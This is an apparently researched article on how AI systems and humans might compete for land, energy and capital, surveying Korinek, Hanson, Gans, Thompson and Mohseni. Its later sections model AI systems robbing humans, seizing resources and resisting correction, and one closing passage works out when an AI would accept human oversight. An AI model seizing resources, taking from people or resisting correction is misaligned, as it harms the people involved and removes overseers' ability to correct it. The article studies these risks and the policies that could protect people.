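Some places have limited new grid connections for data centres. Data centres used 22 per cent of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024, and for several years the national grid operator accepted almost no new ones around Dublin. In late 2025 the Irish regulator adopted a policy under which large new data centres must provide generation or storage to match their demand. The policy protects households from sudden shortages, but a data centre that burns gas on its own site still competes with them for gas.

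Developers' interest in farmland has been more evident than any change in its price. In the Illinois survey, developers or brokers had approached 26 per cent of farm managers about land for a data centre in the first half of 2026, according to AgriNews. Half of the respondents said developers mainly wanted parcels of 100 to 250 acres. For wind or solar, 48 per cent of respondents reported at least one new agreement. Most said an energy lease raises the sale price of a farm by up to 15 per cent. Luke Worrell, who manages farmland in the state, said he had wrongly expected interest to fade.

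Across the region, however, the price of farmland has hardly changed. Purdue University found that top-quality land in Indiana rose by 0.6 per cent in the year to June 2026, while average land fell by 1.1 per cent and poor land by 3.1 per cent. Rents in Iowa fell by 0.4 per cent. Low crop prices may have hidden some effect of energy projects, but rents would be rising if developers were outbidding farmers on a large scale.

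Disputes over water are also mainly local. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres directly consumed about 66 billion litres of water in 2023. That is enough to irrigate about 13,000 hectares of maize, a tiny part of American farmland, assuming the crop needs half a metre of irrigation a year, or 5 million litres per hectare. But a single large data centre in a dry county may draw on the same aquifer as its neighbours' wells, so its water use can matter to them even though the national total is small.

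Memory chips are the most direct example of AI buyers displacing ordinary customers. AI servers need large amounts of memory, and a handful of companies make nearly all of it. In December 2025 one of them, Micron, announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand so that it could supply larger, faster-growing customers. Memory for home computers became much more expensive around that time. A faster laptop is less essential than food, but the episode followed the pattern people fear for energy, land and food, in which supply grows slowly and producers sell to whoever pays more.

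The companies behind these effects expect to earn money from human customers, so the effects are not evidence that AI systems want anything for themselves.

### Shortages that time could cure

High prices encourage people to build. Grid connections, gas turbines and memory factories can take years to deliver, but companies can eventually make more of them, and automated construction might shorten the wait. Scarcity is harder to relieve when it comes from a fixed amount of land or from the physics of energy.

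| Shortage | What could relieve it | What ultimately limits relief |
|---|---|---|
| Power stations and grid connections | Construction | Time, money and permission |
| Memory chips | More factories | Time |
| Minerals | New mines, substitutes and recycling | The energy needed to recover scattered material |
| Farmland | Higher yields, deserts and food made without crops | Land area and sunlight |
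| Energy used on Earth | Solar power or nuclear fusion | Sunlight and waste heat |

Efficiency can also reduce demand for land and electricity. Between 2011 and 2019 the energy that new American solar plants produced per acre rose by 25 to 33 per cent, according to Bolinger and Bolinger. Better chips can do more calculations with the same electricity, but people use more computing when it gets cheaper. If a new chip does twice as much work per kilowatt-hour and people then want three times as much, electricity use rises by half. Pueyo expects this rebound effect to be extreme if firms simply grow as fast as they can.

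Pueyo also suggests that a shortage of materials might favour people, because human bodies consist of common elements that nature recycles, while computers contain scarce minerals that are hard to recover once scattered. If machines became expensive enough to build, employing humans for some work could still be profitable. This depends on engineers failing to find common materials that do the same job.

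Automated farming could make food cheaper by cutting labour costs and helping farmers treat each plant separately. Hans Moravec's 1993 forecast of a collapse in food prices relied on cheap robot production. But robots still need land to grow food, so automation would save the most where wages, rather than rent, are a large part of the cost. In the example of the farmer who pays $15,000 an acre, free labour would hardly affect the price.

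Food made from electricity would help more. Solar panels collect about 20 times as much energy per hectare as maize, so any process that turns more than about 5 per cent of their electricity into edible energy produces more food per hectare than maize. Companies already grow edible bacteria using hydrogen made from water and electricity. If the process were 20 per cent efficient, a year's food for one person would take about 5,300 kilowatt-hours of electricity. At $60 per MWh, that would cost about $320, plus the cost of the equipment. People could then eat without farmland, but the price of their food would depend directly on the price of electricity, and they would be competing with machines for that electricity.

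Data centres and solar plants can also operate where people don't live or farm, such as in deserts and perhaps at sea. Crops need soil, water and a suitable climate, so the best land for farming is not always the best for machines. A machine economy that expanded into the Sahara first would not take over wheat fields for some time. If its electricity use doubled every year from the 2024 level for data centres, its solar plants would fill the Sahara in about 11 years.

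Waste heat limits energy use on Earth even if fusion makes energy abundant, because nearly all the energy that people and machines use ends up as heat. Humanity now uses about 20 terawatts. Using sixty times as much would add about 2.4 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, roughly the warming effect of the carbon dioxide that people have added to the atmosphere. If energy use grew by 3 per cent a year, it would reach that level in about 140 years. Pueyo notes that solar power sent down from space would face the same limit.

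Computers that stayed in space would not heat the Earth, because they could radiate their heat away from it. The Earth intercepts only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so far more energy is available elsewhere in the solar system than machines could collect from fields. This protects farmland only if launching and maintaining equipment becomes cheaper than renting fields before machines need the land. Until then, machines that need more power have a reason to rent fields.

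## Who owns the resources: a model of human and machine populations

When machines need a field that humans own, the humans earn rent that rises with machine demand, but humans get nothing if machines own the field. The economist Anton Korinek examined this difference in a conference talk, *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018).

### Two populations on one piece of land

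Economists normally treat humans as agents, who buy things because they want them, and machines as objects that humans invest in. Korinek instead describes both as entities that absorb resources, supply work, and multiply if they get more than they need to keep going. In an article from the Darden School of Business, he says that electricity has the same economic function for a machine as food has for a person. His talk *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) adds that machines can absorb resources without being conscious.

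In the simplest version of the model, output is:

Y = T^α × (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−α)

T is a fixed factor, such as land or energy. L_h and L_m are the numbers of humans and machines, and A_h and A_m are their productivities. The exponent α is the share of income that goes to the owners of T. The formula adds machine work to human work, so enough machines can always replace a human.

Suppose α is 0.5 and T is 1. A human and a machine each need 1 unit of output to keep going, but a human's productivity is 1 and a machine's is 4. Without machines, output is the square root of the number of humans. A population of 1, which could stand for a billion people, produces the 1 unit it needs, so the population settles there. Half of their income is wages and half is rent.

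If humans own everything, they gain by adding machines as long as each new machine produces more than it uses up. They stop when humans and machines together do as much work as 4 humans would. Output is then 2, which supports 4/3 humans and 2/3 of a machine. Each human earns a wage of 1/4 and receives 3/4 in rent, which together are just enough to live on.

If machines own the land, they multiply until there are 4 of them, producing 4 units and using all 4. A human who worked alongside them would earn 1/8 of a unit and receive no rent, so humans die out.

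Korinek's model also allows humans and machines to share the land. The same formula gives these results:

| Land that humans own | Humans | Machines | Human wage | Rent per human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, before machines exist | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 56% | 1 | 2 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 10% | 0.22 | 3.61 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| None | 0 | 4 | 0.125 | None |

Wages are below subsistence in every row, even the one without machines, because half of all income is paid as rent on land. Whether humans survive therefore depends on who gets the rent. In this example, human owners are better off with machines than without them, although their wage halves.

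This is not true of all machines. In an economy of humans, a machine with a productivity below 2 would produce less than it used up, so human owners would do best to have none. Machines that owned the land could still use it to support themselves.

Korinek gives two interpretations of the case in which humans receive all the rent. Humans may own the machines, or the machines may be "emancipated but broke", free to keep their wages but with no land. A machine's wage then just covers its running costs, so the machine can't save. In this model, legally freeing the machines would not harm humans as long as the machines never acquired land.

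The model's assumption about human numbers fits past farming societies better than rich countries today, where people often have few children despite living far above subsistence. If humans owned all the land and kept their population at 1, each would receive 1.25 units. Machines are more likely to fit the assumption because they are cheap to copy.

### What happens as machines improve

Korinek's long-run result is that human wages and human numbers both fall towards zero as machine productivity grows, unless one of three conditions holds:

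1. AI systems hold no property, so humans receive all the rent.
2. AI systems have no use for any of the fixed factors needed to produce what humans consume.
3. Human work remains essential to something that AI systems need.

Banning AI property would not stop wages from falling as machines become more productive. In the worked example, when humans own everything, their wage is 1 divided by machine productivity, so it drops from 0.25 to 0.01 if productivity rises from 4 to 100. But the total rent rises to 25 units, and if there is still only 1 human, that human receives all of it.

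Humans may not need to own all the land, either. With a machine productivity of 100, owning a tenth of the land would support 4.8 humans, nearly five times as many as all of it did before machines, because better machines make the land more valuable. In this version of the model, human numbers can fall to zero only if humans lose their land.

The example has only one good, which both humans and machines consume, so it leaves out Pueyo's point that food may stay scarce while computing grows. Humans who farmed their own tenth of the land without machines could still support a tenth of the original population.

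A ban on AI property is probably the easiest of Korinek's conditions to meet, since AI systems own nothing today and governments could keep it that way. But humans must also receive the rent. Korinek suggests that sufficiently intelligent machines might earn "agency rents", as a manager does when shareholders can't check every decision and must pay extra for honest work. Machines can also take resources they don't own. Korinek's example is computer viruses, which use other people's computers.

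The condition that AI systems have no use for what humans live on is much less likely to hold for long, because solar panels can be built on wheat fields and food production needs energy. It may roughly hold at first. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017), Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz expect early competition to be mainly for things most people don't need, such as silicon, so humans as a whole benefit from the machines' productivity. They expect competition for land and energy to become fierce only later. If machines moved into space before then, the condition might continue to hold for farmland.

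AI systems still depend on human work in 2026, because people build power stations, repair servers and run chip factories. Full automation would end this dependence by definition. If some jobs were not automated, they would be an exception only if AI systems needed the work, which rules out nursing jobs that exist only because human patients want human nurses. Even if AI systems needed a million human technicians, they would have no reason to pay anyone else. A law requiring a human to approve certain decisions could create more such jobs, but the law would then be protecting them, not the value of the work.

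### Machines as customers

Korinek calls it a fallacy to argue, as people sometimes do, that companies could never let the public become destitute because they would have nobody left to sell to. In the case where machines own the land, 4 machines produce 4 units and use all 4, so the economy is in balance without human customers.

For example, a mining company might sell metal to a chip factory, which sells chips to a data centre. The data centre sells designs for better equipment to the mining company. Like the firms in Pueyo's thought experiment, the three businesses could keep growing without selling anything to households.

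Part of today's economy already consists of spending on machines. *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)* (Korinek, 2019) reclassifies the American national accounts for the second quarter of 2018. Human consumption was 68 per cent of GDP, and investment, which Korinek calls machine absorption, was 18 per cent. He thinks this greatly understates what machines absorb, because companies count much of it as an ordinary business expense. But the investment figure also includes new houses, and companies mostly invest because they expect to sell something to people eventually. The figures show that businesses can be large customers of one another, but not that they could do without human customers today.

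Lost human demand could still cause a severe slump during the transition. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that something similar happened in the Great Depression. Rapid innovation in agriculture reduced the need for farm workers and lowered farm incomes, so rural people bought less from the cities, and many could not afford to move or retrain. Companies that depended on human customers would have a strong reason to support public payments during such a slump, but less reason once most of their customers were machines.

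### How AI systems could come to own assets

An AI system could legally acquire wealth if someone gave it an initial endowment or if the law let it keep its earnings. Korinek says it might then accumulate more than humans do because of higher productivity and greater patience. A more patient system would spend less of its income and have more left to invest.

Suppose humans own 99 per cent of all capital and AI systems own 1 per cent. Everyone earns a return of 5 per cent a year, but humans spend most of theirs, so their capital grows by only 1 per cent a year. If the AI systems reinvest everything, they own half of all capital after about 118 years. If the return is 20 per cent and human capital grows by 4 per cent a year, it takes about 32 years. (These rates are invented and stay constant, which they might not do as capital became abundant.)

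Companies could produce much the same outcome even if AI systems owned nothing themselves. Korinek sees large technology companies as forerunners of artificial agents, because they absorb and accumulate a lot of resources while their shareholders have limited control. Hadfield and Koh write in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) that companies may deploy AI agents across the economy in the coming decade to carry out long, complex tasks with little direct human oversight. If such agents ran a company and always recommended reinvesting the profits, the shareholders would own more and more on paper but might never receive a dividend.

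Wealthy owners might not object to their companies' returns going back into AI. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, describe an industry whose few owners already have nearly everything they want to consume, so they reinvest almost all its returns in AI. In that case, how much of the companies' output humans get to use is more informative than whether humans own the companies.

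The owners might also change. Korinek and Stiglitz consider a future in which rich people use technology to enhance their minds and bodies, and become so much more productive than everyone else that they are effectively a separate species. People who could not afford the enhancements would then have to compete with them for land and energy, just as they would with machines.

### Keeping land and energy in human hands

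Korinek and Stiglitz propose what they call a human "reservation" in an economy dominated by AI. Humans start out owning some of the land and other fixed factors. If the law barred humans from transferring these factors to AI systems, they could keep using them however high the price rose.

They would need such a restriction because selling would be tempting. Suppose a field brings in $1,000 a year. An owner who discounts future income by 4 per cent a year values it at $25,000, while an AI system that discounts by 1 per cent values it at $100,000. A sale at $50,000 looks good to both. But if the owner spends the money, their grandchildren will have neither the field nor its rent.

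A ban on sales would prevent owners from raising money by selling their land, and it might keep some land in uses worth much less than the alternatives. Letting owners rent the land out would partly avoid these problems and give them an income, but a 99-year lease with all the rent paid in advance is hardly different from a sale. An effective reservation would therefore have to limit long leases too.

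Energy needs a different rule because it is used up when consumed. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest giving humans permanent rights to a certain amount of it. In the earlier example of food made from electricity, a right to 5,300 kilowatt-hours a year would feed one person whatever the price of electricity. The alternative is an income that rises with the prices of such resources. If electricity went from $60 to $600 per MWh, an annual payment fixed at the original cost of $320 would cover only about five weeks of food.

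Korinek lists both ideas among long-term policies, along with steering technological progress, which could mean encouraging technology that makes human necessities cheaper. If people needed less land and energy to live, a smaller income or reservation would be enough. Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that halting AI progress is feasible, and note that all these protections fail if superintelligent AI systems use their power to override property rights.

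They do not expect humans would necessarily starve without protection. High prices for space and education might lead more and more people to decide they could not afford children, and the population would shrink. This decline would be slower than a famine and might not look like an emergency.

### Taxing rent

Humans can receive rent without owning land if a government taxes the rent and pays them the money. In the worked example, if machines own all the land but a tax passes the whole rent to humans, the result is the same as if humans owned all the land. A 56 per cent tax supports 1 human and a 10 per cent tax supports 0.22, just as owning those shares of the land would.

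Economists like taxes on land because they don't reduce the amount of land, while a tax on robots discourages people from building them. Korinek and Stiglitz use this point to argue that everyone could gain from machines that replace workers. The machines make resources in fixed supply, such as land, more valuable, and a government can tax part of that gain to compensate workers without discouraging production.

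Korinek and Lockwood extend the idea to radio spectrum, satellite orbits, rare-earth deposits and datasets that nobody can reproduce. They warn that some resources only look fixed. A heavy tax on known mineral deposits, for example, could discourage companies from searching for new ones. They also say taxes on fixed factors can raise only limited revenue in today's economy. But if the danger grew and machines bid up the price of land, these taxes would raise more.

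They propose different taxes for two stages of automation. While humans remain the main consumers, governments could replace lost income-tax revenue by taxing what people buy, including AI services. Once AI systems absorbed most resources for their own purposes, a consumption tax would raise little, so governments would have to tax the AI systems' capital.

Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting from a growing tree. In their model, an AI system owns all capital, and each unit grows to G units in a year after the AI system has spent what it wants. A tax at rate τ gives humans τG this year and leaves (1 − τ)G to grow. If each doubling of human income adds the same amount to human welfare, the best rate is:

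τ = 1 − β

β is the weight people give to next year's welfare compared with this year's. If β is 0.96, the tax is 4 per cent a year. When G is 1.2, capital grows by 15.2 per cent a year after this tax. A 10 per cent tax would bring in more money in each of the first 15 years but less every year after that, because capital would grow by only 8 per cent a year.

The best rate depends on how willing people are to wait. With a lower but common estimate of that willingness, Korinek and Lockwood get about 11 per cent for the same growth. Their model also has no fixed land, so it can't show whether the money would buy enough food. If farmland were scarce, the revenue might grow by 15 per cent a year while food prices grew faster. The tax on capital would then work best together with a tax on land or a reservation. (Korinek has an unpaid seat on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic, which,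 according to a note on Korinek and Lockwood's paper, had no input into it.)

### Spreading the ownership of capital

Governments could also spread ownership before automation is complete. Korinek and Lockwood discuss sovereign wealth funds, which would hold shares in AI companies on the public's behalf, and Universal Basic Capital, which would give each person shares of their own. Under a windfall clause, an AI company promises to share any exceptionally large profits.

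All three would work somewhat like insurance, because the shares pay a lot if AI replaces most workers, just when wages and income-tax revenue fall. If AI disappoints, the shares pay little, but most people still have wages. Korinek and Lockwood therefore favour starting early. Windfall clauses are the weakest of the three, because they are voluntary and the companies that expect the largest profits have the most to lose by signing. Universal Basic Capital has the same problem as land ownership, since people who needed money could sell their shares.

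In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) argue that a global and highly progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality after full automation. Until now, when rich people accumulated more capital, they raised wages and lowered returns on capital, which limited inequality. Once machines can fully replace workers, this effect stops, and almost everything would eventually belong to whoever saved the most, or to their heirs.

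They add that the best investments may not be open to everyone. The proportion of American corporate capital in private firms, whose shares ordinary savers mostly can't buy, rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. A public fund that bought only stock-market shares would miss the start-ups that might grow fastest.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) questions their case for the tax. He points out that their scenario combines many separate issues, including how easily machines can replace workers, how fast equipment wears out, who really pays a tax and whether countries can coordinate. Coordination matters because data centres can move to a country with lower taxes. A country can tax land rent without waiting for others to do the same, because land can't move.

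### People who own nothing

About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or more debts than assets, according to Trammell and Patel, and 42 per cent owned no shares in 2022. Many others own little besides a house, which would probably be of little help to them in an automated economy, because most of a house's value comes from the building or from being near other people. The price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, land that might be far more useful to an economy that needed room for solar panels.

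Korinek's model treats humans as a single group, so it can't show what happens to those who own no land. The worked example can be extended to include them. Suppose humans own all the land, but a tenth of them own all of the human share. The other nine tenths earn a wage of 1/4 and need another 3/4 to live. How heavily the state would have to tax rent to support them depends on human numbers and machine productivity:

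| Humans | Machine productivity | Tax on rent needed to support everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1.33 | 4 | 90% |
| 1 | 4 | 68% |
| 1 | 100 | 3.6% |

With 1.33 humans, there is just enough for everyone to live on, so the landowners would have to give up everything above subsistence. With more productive machines and a stable population, a small tax is enough to support everyone, even though wages are close to zero. This supports Bostrom's view that a small fraction of the owners' wealth could provide for everyone else, provided machines don't own the land and the owners agree to pay or the state can make them.

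Most of the proposals would operate within one country, and many of the people with the least property live in other countries. An American wealth fund would pay nothing to a landless labourer in Malawi. Poor countries have often grown faster than rich ones by combining imported equipment with cheap labour, but Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or stop once machines can replace workers. Incomes would then depend mainly on how much capital each country started with.

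Countries with valuable natural resources may do better. Trammell and Patel mention the data centres that American companies are building in the Gulf states. A poor country with a sunny desert could likewise charge rent on land for solar plants, but its landless citizens would benefit only if the government collected the rent and shared it with them.

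## Whether trade, law and bargaining would protect human property

Courts and police enforce people's property rights today. If AI systems became stronger than any human government, humans would keep their land and shares only as long as the AI systems had a reason to let them. The AI systems might need property law for their own dealings, gain from trading with humans, or still be vulnerable to harm from humans. If none of these were true, humans would keep their property only if the AI systems cared what happened to people.

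### Law that machines would need too

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), Robin Hanson argues that capable robots would be better neighbours than stupid ones as long as they obeyed the law, and that their values matter much less. When he asked his law and economics students what kind of robots they would want in future, most chose stupid, short-lived ones that would stay below humans in status. Hanson compares the choice to picking a foreign country to retire to. Retirees want low prices and safety from thieves, and care little what values the locals report to pollsters. Humans among far more capable robots would be in a similar position, because they would have few skills to sell and would live on "retirement income" from what they own.

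Hanson's main condition is that robots use the same law to keep the peace with humans as they use among themselves. Robots that own things and sign contracts need such a law, so a robot that undermined it to rob humans would put its own property at risk. In another post, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he points out that people have long used trade, contracts, law and treaties to keep the peace with others who look, talk and act differently.

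Some readers still expected robots to exterminate humans, and Hanson answered them the next day in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*. He writes that working people could rob today's retirees if they all acted together, but that this would be hard to organise, and everyone who took part would have to wonder which group would be robbed next.

A hypothetical example shows how strong the fear of later robbery would need to be to protect humans. Suppose humans own 1 per cent of all wealth and AI systems own the rest in equal parts. If the AI systems rob the humans and share the proceeds equally, each becomes about 1 per cent richer. The robbery is a bad deal if it leaves each of them with more than a 1 per cent risk of losing everything in a later round. If humans owned 20 per cent, the robbery would pay at any risk below 20 per cent, so by this reasoning humans are safer when they own little.

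*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a blog post about Hanson's claim, describes law as a promise by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack. Anyone who wants to break the promise must recruit a majority before being reported. Neither this difficulty nor the fear of being attacked next depends on human nature, so both could restrain machines. Compassion and conformity may also help sustain law today, and machines might have less of either. Few people feel compassion for criminals and hated minorities, so their treatment is a better test of whether law works without compassion than the treatment of retirees. The post's author thinks law usually gives even these groups some protection, but admits to not having studied the question much.

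An obvious distinction between humans and machines would weaken the protection. If every AI system regarded humans as a special case, robbing them would not make any AI system fear that it was next. The post therefore recommends a wide mixture of robots, humans and combinations of the two, all under one legal system. Hanson similarly advises against especially heavy taxes on uploads (his word then for emulated humans).

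Applying a single law to everyone conflicts with the human reservation that Korinek and Stiglitz propose, which would bar AI systems from owning certain land. The reservation protects humans from being outbid by machines, a different risk from the robbery that a single law guards against.

### An economy without law

Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from the opposite assumption, that agents can take whatever weaker agents own. He uses the "jungle economy" model, which the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein devised in 2007, and adds an AI whose goal is to make paperclips, a standard example of a harmless-sounding goal that could use unlimited resources. If the AI is stronger than every human and could still use the last unit of resources to make more paperclips, it takes everything.

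The AI may have to use up resources to become stronger. Suppose 100 people own 10 units each, and the AI starts out weaker than all of them. If becoming strong enough to rob the next person always takes 6 units, the AI gains a net 4 units each time and continues until it has robbed all 100. If the amount needed starts near zero and rises by 0.2 units with each person, the AI stops after about 50, because robbing anyone else would use more units than it brought in.

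The jungle economy does not allow weaker agents to form coalitions, whereas the blog post describes law as a coalition against the strong. Gans's result therefore does not contradict Hanson's, because the two apply to different situations. No coalition can stop an AI that is stronger than everyone else combined, but if a thousand AI systems have similar strength, the rest could together stop any one of them.

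Gans himself concludes that the paperclip maker would choose not to become more powerful. He assumes that an AI can gain power only by building a second AI that specialises in doing so. The second AI would be stronger than the first and would take its resources too, so the paperclip maker would foresee this and never build it. Humans should hesitate to build a powerful AI for the same reason. Gans acknowledges that the argument fails if an AI can improve itself while keeping its original goal, or if humans build a power-seeking AI themselves, perhaps for an army.

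Gans adds that AI systems without power would have to trade for everything they got, so they could not make humans worse off. This is true in his model, where people live on what they own. But a tenant farmer whose landlord willingly sells the farm to a solar company is worse off.

### Rights for AI systems

Existing law gives AI systems no property that they could lose by misbehaving. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, expect that human-level AI systems will by default pursue goals humans don't want, which could lead to violent conflict. They describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace. These invented payoffs have that structure:

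| | AI systems stay peaceful | AI systems attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans stay peaceful** | 3 each | Humans 0, AI systems 5 |
| **Humans attack** | Humans 5, AI systems 0 | 1 each |

If humans are peaceful, AI systems get a payoff of 5 by attacking and 3 by keeping the peace. If humans attack, AI systems get 1 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. Humans face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1.

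*AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes letting AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, as companies can. Humans and AI systems could then make many small trades that benefit both. An earlier version of the paper says that a right not to be needlessly harmed, like the one many animals have, would achieve little.

Suppose peace lets each side earn another 1 a year from trade, and an attack would end the trade. If both sides expect the trade to last more than two years, peace is worth more than the 5 from a surprise attack. Each side must still trust the other, because a side that expects an attack does better to strike first. If automation reduces the AI systems' gain from trade to 0.1 a year, they need to expect more than 20 years of trade. If the gain falls to zero, the rights no longer give them any reason to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable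 AI systems, which "may simply not need anything from humans" (quoted in Mohseni).

The proposal also has a drawback in the competition scenario, because AI systems with property rights could buy land, and in Korinek's model humans die out if machines own all of it. A legislature could give AI systems the right to own money and computers but not farmland. The AI systems would then have something to lose in a conflict, and humans would keep the rent from farmland.

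Matthew Barnett, who forecast that wages would probably fall below subsistence, made a related case in a 2024 essay, *Consider granting AIs freedom*. According to Mohseni, Barnett argues that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. If its goals are limited and humans only want to consume, it can give them what they want using few resources, whereas it would lose something in a war. An AI whose final goal was to hurt people would be an exception.

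### When rival AI systems protect humans

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) describes how competition between machines could help humans, although it usually appears in this scenario as a danger because it drives up the price of resources. In the paper's model, a superintelligent AI with no concern for humans wants zinc, which humans own, and can either buy it or steal it. The AI buys if a government can punish theft and punishing costs less than the theft would.

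Thompson then supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals nearby, and that some people can move their zinc production to a rival that takes less. This gives the local AI a reason to "skim", taking only as much as people will put up with. Suppose it can either skim 40 units a year or steal 100 once and then collect only 10 a year because people have left. If it values next year's zinc at 90 per cent of this year's, skimming forever is worth 400 units to it and stealing is worth 190. It would steal only if it valued next year's zinc at less than two thirds of this year's.

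People who can't leave may still avoid losing everything. If a single dominant AI took all they had, they would have no reason to produce more, so a patient AI would tax them and let them keep working. Thompson adds that it might even bind itself to a fixed tax rate, as some kings did, so that people would invest.

In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one opportunity to take anything, so it has no future income to protect. People could respond by producing only what they need to live on and offering to make zinc for the AI if it pays in advance, since it can't steal zinc that doesn't exist yet. The AI pays if zinc delivered later is worth more to it than leaving humans alone. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires that humans can't punish the AI, that they can't leave, and that the AI is impatient. He therefore warns that designing AI systems to care only about the near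 future, which some researchers suggest as a safety measure, could backfire.

These results depend on humans producing something the AI could not produce more profitably itself. Thompson appeals to comparative advantage, suggesting that the AI would have better things to do than make zinc. But suppose it can seize the mine, run it with its own machines and get 60 units a year. That is more than the 40 it could skim, so it steals the mine no matter how patient it is. Under full automation, the AI could often do the same with mines, farms and power stations.

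The option to leave is also worth less to landowners, who can't take their land to another country the way an engineer can take her skills. The patience that keeps an AI from stealing would also help it outbid humans for land.

Thompson thinks an AI that needed nothing from humans would have little reason to steal from them, though it might cause pollution or other side effects, which humans could pay it to reduce. This would be true of an AI that mined asteroids, but an AI that needed no human workers and still wanted human land would be more like the AI that seized the mine.

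Mohseni argues that competition among AI systems can raise the human share of output only as far as the value humans add. If human cooperation adds 15 per cent of an AI's total output, several systems competing for it will bid the human share up to 15 per cent. If it adds only 2 per cent, the share stops at 2 per cent however many systems compete, because competition doesn't make human work more useful to them.

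### What humans could get by bargaining

Mohseni's paper, which also contains the model of selection between aligned and misaligned variants, calculates when an agreement with AI would leave humans at least as well off as they were before AI. Humans and an AI divide a fixed amount of resources. Human welfare is:

welfare = 1 − e^(−sx)

Here x is the share of resources that humans get, and s is how productive those resources are in their hands. Before AI, humans had everything and s was 1, so their welfare was 0.63. If AI makes resources ten times as productive, s is 10, and humans need only a 10 per cent share to be as well off as before.

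Each party will accept any deal that beats its disagreement point, which is what it gets without a deal. For humans, this can be much worse than life before AI, because the AI might take their land and energy or outbid humans for them. Both sides can therefore accept a peaceful agreement that leaves humans worse off than if AI had never existed.

An AI that does not care about humans will let them have the 10 per cent only if refusing would cost it more. Refusing has two possible costs: the AI loses whatever humans contribute to its output, and humans may damage what it has. Both are measured as a share of what the AI could produce at best. Their sum must be larger than the share humans need:

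| Output the AI would lose without humans | Damage humans could do | Sum | Can humans get 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 30% | Yes |
| 5% | 8% | 13% | Yes |
| 5% | 2% | 7% | No |
| 0% | 12% | 12% | Yes |
| 0% | 1.2% | 1.2% | No |

The last two rows could describe the same humans, with the same power to do damage, before and after the AI becomes ten times as productive. In the fourth row, humans depend entirely on their threat to do damage, and the AI would be better off without them.

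A large enough sum makes a good deal possible but does not guarantee it. Suppose the AI needs human workers, and a 5 per cent share is enough to keep them working. If the AI can dictate terms, it offers only that share, and human welfare drops from 0.63 to 0.39, unless humans could do better by refusing. Across 16,384 combinations of assumptions, the AI depended on humans enough for a good deal in 62 per cent, but humans got one from an AI that did not care about them in only 37 per cent. These figures are not probabilities, because Mohseni chose the ranges for the assumptions.

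Humans also lose bargaining power if they compete with each other. If an AI can get the same work from five countries, each has a reason to undercut the others, and the winner earns no more than it would without a deal. A small group that controls something irreplaceable, such as the chip supply, can do much better. In one of Mohseni's examples, such a group, making up 5 per cent of the population, stays at least as well off as before AI until the AI can produce 92 per cent of its output without humans. The other 95 per cent need the AI to care about them much earlier, though this result depends on assuming that they bargain from a weaker position and would lose more in a conflict.

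### How much an independent AI would have to care

Once an AI needs nothing from humans and has nothing to fear from them, they depend on its goodwill. Mohseni describes goodwill as a weight between 0 and 1 that the AI puts on human welfare, with the rest on its own goal. The smallest weight that could leave humans as well off as before is:

minimum weight = κx / (κx + b)

The AI's capability, κ, is how much of its own goal it achieves with each unit of resources. The share humans need is x, and b is their welfare before AI. Giving humans the share costs the AI κx in terms of its own goal and adds b to human welfare, so the weight must be large enough for the second to matter more. With x at 0.1 and b at 0.63, the results are:

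| Capability of the AI | Minimum weight | Weight needed if the AI can dictate terms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.996 |

Training might teach an AI to care about something that only resembles human welfare, such as satisfaction scores. If half of each improvement in human welfare shows up in the scores, an AI that gives the scores a weight of 0.94 behaves like one that gives human welfare a weight of 0.89, which is too little at a capability of 100.

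The numbers have no meaning outside the model, because there is no natural way to compare units of human welfare with units of an AI's goal. Measuring welfare in units a hundred times smaller, so that the old level was 63 instead of 0.63, would lower the minimum weight at a capability of 100 from 0.94 to 0.14. The upward trend holds in any units, but it depends on Mohseni's premise of insatiable goals. Of the 16,384 combinations, 42 per cent required a weight between 0.9 and 0.9999 when the value of the goal grew with capability, and none did when it stayed the same.

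### Three replies to Mohseni

Growth could shrink the share of resources needed to support humans, and Mohseni agrees that this can matter a lot. If human productivity rises as fast as the AI's capability, the weight needed when the AI can dictate terms stays at 0.73, whether both are 10 or both are 1,000. But he doubts that productivity can keep up, because people need some land, food and energy however good technology gets. And an AI that cares nothing for humans, and doesn't need or fear them, has no reason to give up even a tiny amount of resources for them.

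An independent AI might also leave humans alone. Mohseni accepts that humans would then lose nothing, provided the AI can get what it wants without using anything they have. But an AI with insatiable goals would eventually want their resources and could outbid them.

He also accepts Barnett's argument for people who want only to consume. But people may also want to stay in control, and an AI has some reason to resist correction even if its goal is limited. Suppose humans value control as much as consumption, and the AI can dictate terms and would otherwise fully achieve its goal. If humans with full control would correct the AI 10 per cent of the time, it would accept their control only if it gave what they value a weight of at least 0.17, and this threshold rises to 0.5 if they would correct it half the time. Better oversight, which would correct the AI more often, therefore requires an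 AI that cares more about humans.

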